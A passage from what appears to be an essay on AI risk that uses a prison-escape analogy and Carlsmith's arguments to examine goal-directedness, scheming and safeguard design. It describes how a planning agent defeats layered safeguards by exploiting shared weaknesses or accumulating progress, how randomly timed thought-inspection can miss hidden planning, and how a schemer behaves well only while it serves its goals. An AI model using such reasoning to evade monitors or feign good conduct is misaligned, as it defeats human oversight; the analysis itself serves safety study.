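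Psychologically, Bob resembles Carol, since they do the same things for the same reasons about 96 per cent of the time, but a prison architect should group him with Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90 per cent reliable. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail to hold Carol on a given occasion is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The calculation doesn't apply to Bob or Alice, because either would work out how to make all five layers fail at once, perhaps by setting off a fire alarm that unlocks every door.

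Bob could get through all five layers much sooner than calculated, even if the layers really were independent. Suppose each layer fails on one day in ten. If Carol passes the doors once a day, she can expect to wait 100,000 days, or about 274 years, to find all five open. If Bob can get past the layers one at a time and keep his progress, for instance by copying a key on the day a guard leaves it out, he needs an average of ten days for each layer, or fifty in total.

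The commenter concluded that the important question is whether explicit optimization for a bad goal correctly explains any non-negligible part of a system's behaviour. Another participant replied that the argument for risk doesn't require explicit optimization at all, because a system's capabilities may carry over to new situations while its objective, as defined by the intentional stance, does not.

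An inspector would also have trouble detecting that Bob is working on his escape. If she could read his thoughts at random moments, she would have a 1/24 chance of catching him at it each time. She would need 71 independent readings for a 95 per cent chance of catching him at least once, since (23/24)⁷¹ is just under 0.05. If she took readings only during the day, she would miss the half hour when he does most of this thinking.

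### Whether the danger has a threshold

The difference between Bob and Carol doesn't establish a sharp line between explicit and implicit goals, because a threshold in consequences can have other causes. Suppose an escape takes 160 hours of planning. Alice, who plans for 16 hours a day, is ready in 10 days, and Bob, who plans for one hour a day, is ready in 160. Now consider two prisoners serving ten years, or 3,650 days, who plan for much less time. One plans for three minutes a day, is ready after 3,200 days, and escapes. The other plans for two minutes a day and would need 4,800 days, so the prison releases her first. The outcome changes completely somewhere between two and three minutes, even though nothing special happens to the prisoner's goal there. The exact point depends on the length of the sentence and the difficulty of the escape.

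These prisoners, however, differ in the scope of their goal, not in how explicit it is while they are planning. To vary explicitness, we can add Dan, who never thinks about escaping but habitually tries doors. He tries the first door twenty times a day and goes as far as he can each time. If each attempt is independent, he will find all five layers open about once in 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. Dan might then begin to favour doors that have opened before, later remember which guards are careless, and eventually save what he has noticed for a particular night. His habit would gradually turn into Bob's project, and the risk would rise, either smoothly or suddenly depending on the prison.

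Dan also shows that an implicit tendency can be dangerous if it gets enough chances. If a language model had a comparable habit and took part in a million conversations a day, it would encounter a 1-in-100,000 coincidence about ten times a day.

Different precautions work against the two prisoners, though. A sixth layer of the same quality would make Dan's escapes ten times rarer, so he could expect to wait nearly 137 years, but it would delay Bob by only another ten days. Independent safeguards work against accidents and blind habits, while stopping a planner requires safeguards that hold even when someone is looking for a weakness they share. An architect who can't tell which kind of prisoner she has should therefore build for Bob, which she can do without knowing exactly where Dan's habit becomes a plan.

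### What scheming requires

Explicitness probably matters most for deciding whether to guard against scheming. A model that is helpful out of habit can just keep being helpful. Carlsmith argues that a schemer's good behaviour has to depend on a calculation that behaving well serves its goals, and that the schemer must be ready to stop when it no longer does. Its habits can't be completely fixed, so scheming seems to need a cleaner form of goal-directedness than helpfulness does. He thinks AlphaStar is plausibly goal-directed to some extent, because it adapts to some changes in ways that help it win. But it would have to be substantially more goal-directed to play well only as part of a long-term plan for power.

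This is a reason to match precautions to the degree of goal-directedness, though it doesn't give a sharp line either. If values and skills are mixed, a schemer may also do its work worse than a model that likes the work. In Carlsmith's example, an animal rights advocate takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. He is likely to work less efficiently than an equally able colleague who loves the tasks, because he handles the animals more gently and the work distresses him, and an overseer might notice. Carlsmith adds that spies often perform well in governments they despise, so good work is weak evidence of sincerity.

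In a later essay about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Carlsmith puts even less weight on internal structure. The book argues that training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that become catastrophic in more powerful systems. He replies that human behaviour also comes from a tangle, and that what matters is how the whole system behaves, especially when it has an opportunity to go rogue. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, but many are still reliable enough to use.

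Carlsmith describes the relevant motives, for both Bob and an AI, with four quantities: how satisfied Bob is with staying in prison, how averse he is to the means of escape, how much he fears a failed attempt, and how much he wants what he would gain outside. Each comes in degrees, and an AI could have strong inhibitions about seizing power whether it stored them as a rule or was only disposed to act that way. Because such inhibitions concern actions more than distant outcomes, Carlsmith thinks they can be somewhat strange and still keep people safe. He doubts the same is true of a long-term goal that an AI optimizes extremely hard.

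Carlsmith doesn't think this makes internal structure irrelevant. An AI with inhibitions and a long-term goal might look for the nearest plan that its inhibitions happen to allow, much as Bob might refuse to hurt a guard but be willing to steal his keys. Carlsmith also concedes that the less human-like an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a new case. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs smarter than people to turn down power if their motives are that strange.
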